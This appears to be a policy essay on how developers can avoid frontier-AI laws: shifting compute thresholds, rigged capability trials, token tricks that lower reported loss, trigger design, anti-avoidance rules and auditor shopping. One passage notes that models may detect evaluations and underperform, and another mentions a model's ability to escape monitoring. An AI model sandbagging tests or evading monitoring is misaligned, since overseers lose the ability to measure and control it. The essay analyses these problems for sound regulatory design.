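The most complete failure in the article is a 1992 American law on home music recording. Congress made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties and defined the devices in great detail, expecting digital tape to become standard. But the definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives, so when the technology changed, manufacturers could escape the law without planning to. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled that the law did not cover the device because it copied from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

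The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 failed because the Soviet Union deliberately worked around it. The treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union built missiles that would leave orbit before circling the earth once. The Soviet government did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

The article recommends using fewer proxies, but doesn't conclude that lawmakers should avoid all imperfect ones. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. The article also recommends stating a rule's purpose clearly, and reviewing and updating rules often. SB 53 states its purposes and has a yearly review, but nobody can update it quickly.

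### A lower threshold, or one that falls every year

Legislators could write the expected drift into the law, so that the threshold falls automatically. Using the sixfold estimate, the law would divide the threshold by six every year. If that rate were exactly right, a developer could stay below the threshold only by building a less capable model than legislators originally had in mind. That would restore the condition under which Heim and Koessler considered compute hard to game.

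The law's assumed rate of efficiency gains will not be exactly right. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and the law assumes a sixfold gain each year, but the actual gain is threefold. After three years the threshold is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the original capability still takes 3.7 × 10^24, so the law covers models far weaker than intended. If the law assumes threefold and the actual gain is sixfold, a developer can reach the original capability after three years with an eighth of the threshold compute.

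A developer with secret methods can also avoid a compute threshold that is indexed to the industry's average efficiency. A company that needs half the usual compute could train a model with the targeted ability and stay well below the threshold. An agency could reduce this advantage by requiring large developers to report their efficiency gains in confidence and basing the index on those reports.

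Legislators would also have to decide whether the threshold should target a fixed level of danger or the frontier. If they are worried about a specific danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute, even if it eventually covers hundreds of developers. If they want to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should move with those models and stop covering models that have only older abilities. SB 53 contains both aims, since it defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm but ties its yearly review to the frontier.

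A low threshold is also harder to police. backslashN worries that proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. As the compute needed to train such models falls, more clusters become large enough, and nobody will be monitoring some of them.

### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do avoids the detour through compute. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, describes one of the more direct methods, which simulates a large part of a threat from beginning to end. For a biological attack, evaluators might ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The result is:

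uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 30 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 points. If a law covered models with an uplift above 15 points, a developer could run several small trials and report only the lowest result. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to register each trial in advance and publish all the results, as drug regulators do for clinical trials.

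A developer could also weaken the model during the test, for instance by giving it few tools or little time for each problem. The model might underperform without instruction from the company, because recent models often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Evaluators can test the strongest configuration the company uses, disguise the test as ordinary work, or briefly train the model on the task to bring out hidden ability, but none of these methods is certain to work.

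Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as scores rise. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. A legal trigger at 85 percent would have identified the leading model in 2023, but two years later it couldn't have separated the leading models from many cheaper ones. An agency would have to replace the test regularly, and California's officials lack that kind of updating power.

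A high score on a capability test shows that a model has an ability, but a model can have the ability and still score low. The tests are therefore safer as a reason to bring a model under a law than as a reason to exempt it. The Commission's guidelines allow the second use by letting a developer contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about its model's capabilities. This gives the developer a strong incentive not to search hard for abilities that would weaken its case.

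### Pre-training loss

Pachocki's proposed limits on pre-training loss would reflect efficiency gains that compute thresholds miss. When a developer finds a more efficient method and uses the same compute, the loss falls. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and he published Anthropic's figures in reply.

Companies can change the number without changing the model's ability, however. Besides the tricks that Larsen and colleagues describe, a company could alter its tokens. Developers usually measure loss per token, but they choose for themselves how long a token is. A comparable figure is:

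loss per byte = loss per token ÷ average bytes per token

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.90 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, which gives 0.475 per byte. An equally good model with 5-byte tokens would have a loss of 2.375 per token. If a rule set a minimum loss of 2.0 per token, the first model would breach it and the second would comply. Regulators could close this gap by measuring loss per byte, on text that the developer hasn't seen.

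Even with such corrections, loss would not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage of training that Kaplan fears a limit would encourage. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

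Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between laboratories, but they think loss limits would be useful as one part of a wider system. Loss would probably work better as a test of which models a law covers than as a limit on training. Companies would have less reason to distort their loss figures if the consequence were having to write reports rather than having to stop training.

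### Several triggers and a power to designate

A law with several triggers can join them with "and" or with "or", and the choice strongly affects how easily a company can avoid it. If the costs of avoiding each trigger are separate, then:

cost of avoiding "A and B" = the smaller of the two costs

cost of avoiding "A or B" = the two costs added together

A hypothetical developer has $510 million in revenue and plans to train a model above the compute threshold. Turning away enough business to bring its revenue down to $500 million would cost it $10 million, and training a smaller model would cost it $50 million. SB 53's upper tier applies only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so this developer can avoid it for $10 million. If either one were enough to trigger the tier, the developer would have to reduce both, at a cost of $60 million.

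The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of size, including more than $10 billion in market value, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 staff working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 operations or whatever figure a commission later sets. If meeting any one of them were enough, such a list would easily cover the laboratory in the earlier example, which had $4 billion from investors but only $60 million in revenue.

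It would also cover companies that pose little danger. A business that resells other developers' models could have 500 AI staff without training anything. The initiative therefore covers a company only if it also controls AI systems with frontier capabilities. This excludes some low-risk companies, but it again makes coverage depend on meeting two conditions, so a company could focus on disputing the capability test.

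The argument for letting officials designate a model that meets none of the triggers, as the European Commission can, is that no list of triggers will cover every case. Developers can't plan around this power as they can around the 10^25 threshold, because staying under the numerical thresholds doesn't guarantee an exemption. But officials can designate only models they know about, and a company below every threshold has little duty to tell them anything. A short confidential notice for every model above a tenth of the compute threshold would help, and would cost companies almost nothing.

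### Anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and sold the shares. Each step fitted the tax code's definition of a corporate reorganisation. The US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose.

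Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it besides saving federal income tax. Britain adopted a narrower rule in 2013, aimed at arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. An independent panel gives an opinion before HMRC applies the rule.

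General anti-avoidance rules have a mixed record. Canada has had one since 1988, but its government lost important cases under it. In 2024 Parliament widened the rule to cover transactions for which avoiding tax was one of the main purposes. Ireland and the United States both had general anti-avoidance rules during the two decades in which multinationals used the "Double Irish". Such rules work better against artificial steps like Gregory's than against foreign subsidiaries and licences that a company has really set up and that the law seems to allow.

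An AI law could borrow the idea by treating a model as above the compute threshold if its developer arranged the training mainly to stay below it. This would catch arbitrage such as the earlier example, in which a developer cut its data from 42 to 40 trillion tokens on its lawyers' advice. It would not address drift, because a developer that stays below the threshold simply because its methods are efficient has an ordinary business purpose.

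Several countries also require people to disclose tax avoidance schemes. Since 2004, promoters in Britain have had to tell HMRC about schemes with certain features soon after they start to offer them. HMRC issues a number for the scheme, users put it on their tax returns, and the government can close the loophole in its next finance bill. The United States has similar requirements for transactions that the IRS has listed as abusive. The number of new schemes disclosed in Britain fell sharply after the early years. Some advisers left the business, but some of the remaining promoters either argued that their schemes lacked the features that require disclosure or ignored the requirement.

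For AI, a disclosure duty might be more useful than a general anti-avoidance rule. It could require developers to report any decision to shrink, split or relocate a training run for legal reasons. They could still go ahead, but legislators would learn of the gap in the rules within weeks. A developer that hid the gap would be breaking the disclosure rule, so lawful arbitrage would become evasion, which whistleblowers could report and investigators could pursue.

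### The cost of wide discretion

A disadvantage of both designation powers and anti-avoidance rules is that a company can't be sure in advance whether the law applies to it. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and may commit tens of millions of dollars to it. If an official can later decide that the model is covered, the developer may add precautions it doesn't need or keep the model out of that market. Large companies can pay lawyers to predict what officials will do, so uncertainty tends to hurt smaller ones more.

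Vague wording can also give officials power that nobody intended. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes an American law that makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it covered people who shared a password with a partner or looked at social media at work. Courts narrowed it only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules. One court warned that such rarely enforced crimes "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

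In its framework, Anthropic suggests limits on an agency's power to penalise or block models. The agency might be able to act only on listed violations, or only by going to court, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had a particular reason to care about this in June, when it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk.

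The leaked draft went much further in limiting discretion. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model, and no other agency could have suspended one, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This process would protect developers well but could be slow in an emergency.

Advance rulings, which tax authorities already issue, offer a compromise. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction, and the authority says how it will treat that transaction. An AI agency could promise developers an answer within 60 days and stand by that answer unless the developer had left out something important or the model turned out much more capable than expected. Companies would gain certainty, and officials would learn from the requests where developers were looking for gaps.

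### Searching a draft bill for loopholes

Legislators can keep precise rules and still remove many of the gaps if they have AI models search a bill for loopholes before they vote on it. The loophole studies give some support for this. Liu and colleagues got good results from fairly small models, so a legislature wouldn't need the best model available. Sadler and Sherburn found a low success rate per attempt, which suggests running many attempts and using several different models.

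Drafters would first write down which systems the bill should cover, with examples close to the boundary. They would then give the models the bill, ask them to act as a developer with a particular budget and corporate structure, and request lawful plans that reduce the developer's duties. Lawyers and engineers would sort the results. This would take most of the effort because models often accept schemes that don't work, as the tax studies found. After amending the bill, the drafters would repeat the search and check the new text against their examples to make sure it hadn't started to cover harmless systems.

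How drafters write amendments matters as much as how they search for exploits, because a patch that copies an exploit's wording leaves the same method usable in other forms, as in Liu and colleagues' longer runs. This could happen with SB 53's gap over synthetic data. Suppose a model proposes that a developer have a subsidiary generate the training data so that the computing doesn't count. A narrow patch would count computing used by subsidiaries, and the developer would then buy the data from an independent contractor. A patch aimed at the method would count all computing used to generate data for the model, whoever did the work. It would need an exception for old public datasets, and drafters would have to test that exception too.

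Nobody knows what share of the gaps in a frontier AI bill a model would find. Searching the text would also reveal little about drift, which comes from changes outside the text, so drafters would need separate forecasts of training efficiency. Companies can search the finished law with newer models for as long as it stays in force, so legislators would have to repeat the search, for example before each yearly review under SB 53, and be able to act on what they found.

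### Independent auditors

Auditors can check facts that a company would otherwise report about itself, such as its compute totals or its reasons for not reporting an incident. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 in 2025, according to the California State Assembly. The two auditing laws of 2026 partly revive the idea. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027, and a court may consider an audit if someone sues the company over harm. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. California is the third state with an independent verification law for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

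Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, and a developer that has to hire one may look for the most lenient. Suppose five auditors would each reject a risky model with a probability of 80 percent, independently of one another. If the developer can approach all five and publish only the best result, its chance of finding at least one that approves is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

If an agency assigns one auditor at random, the chance is 20 percent. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests a licensing system and pooled funding, so that an evaluator doesn't depend on one company for income. The leaked draft bill included no licensing, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc.

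Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can yet evaluate a frontier model well. The framework suggests that a government agency could eventually do the audits itself. Either way, audits under these proposals would apply only to developers that the law already covers, so there would still be nobody checking the compute total of a company outside the definitions.
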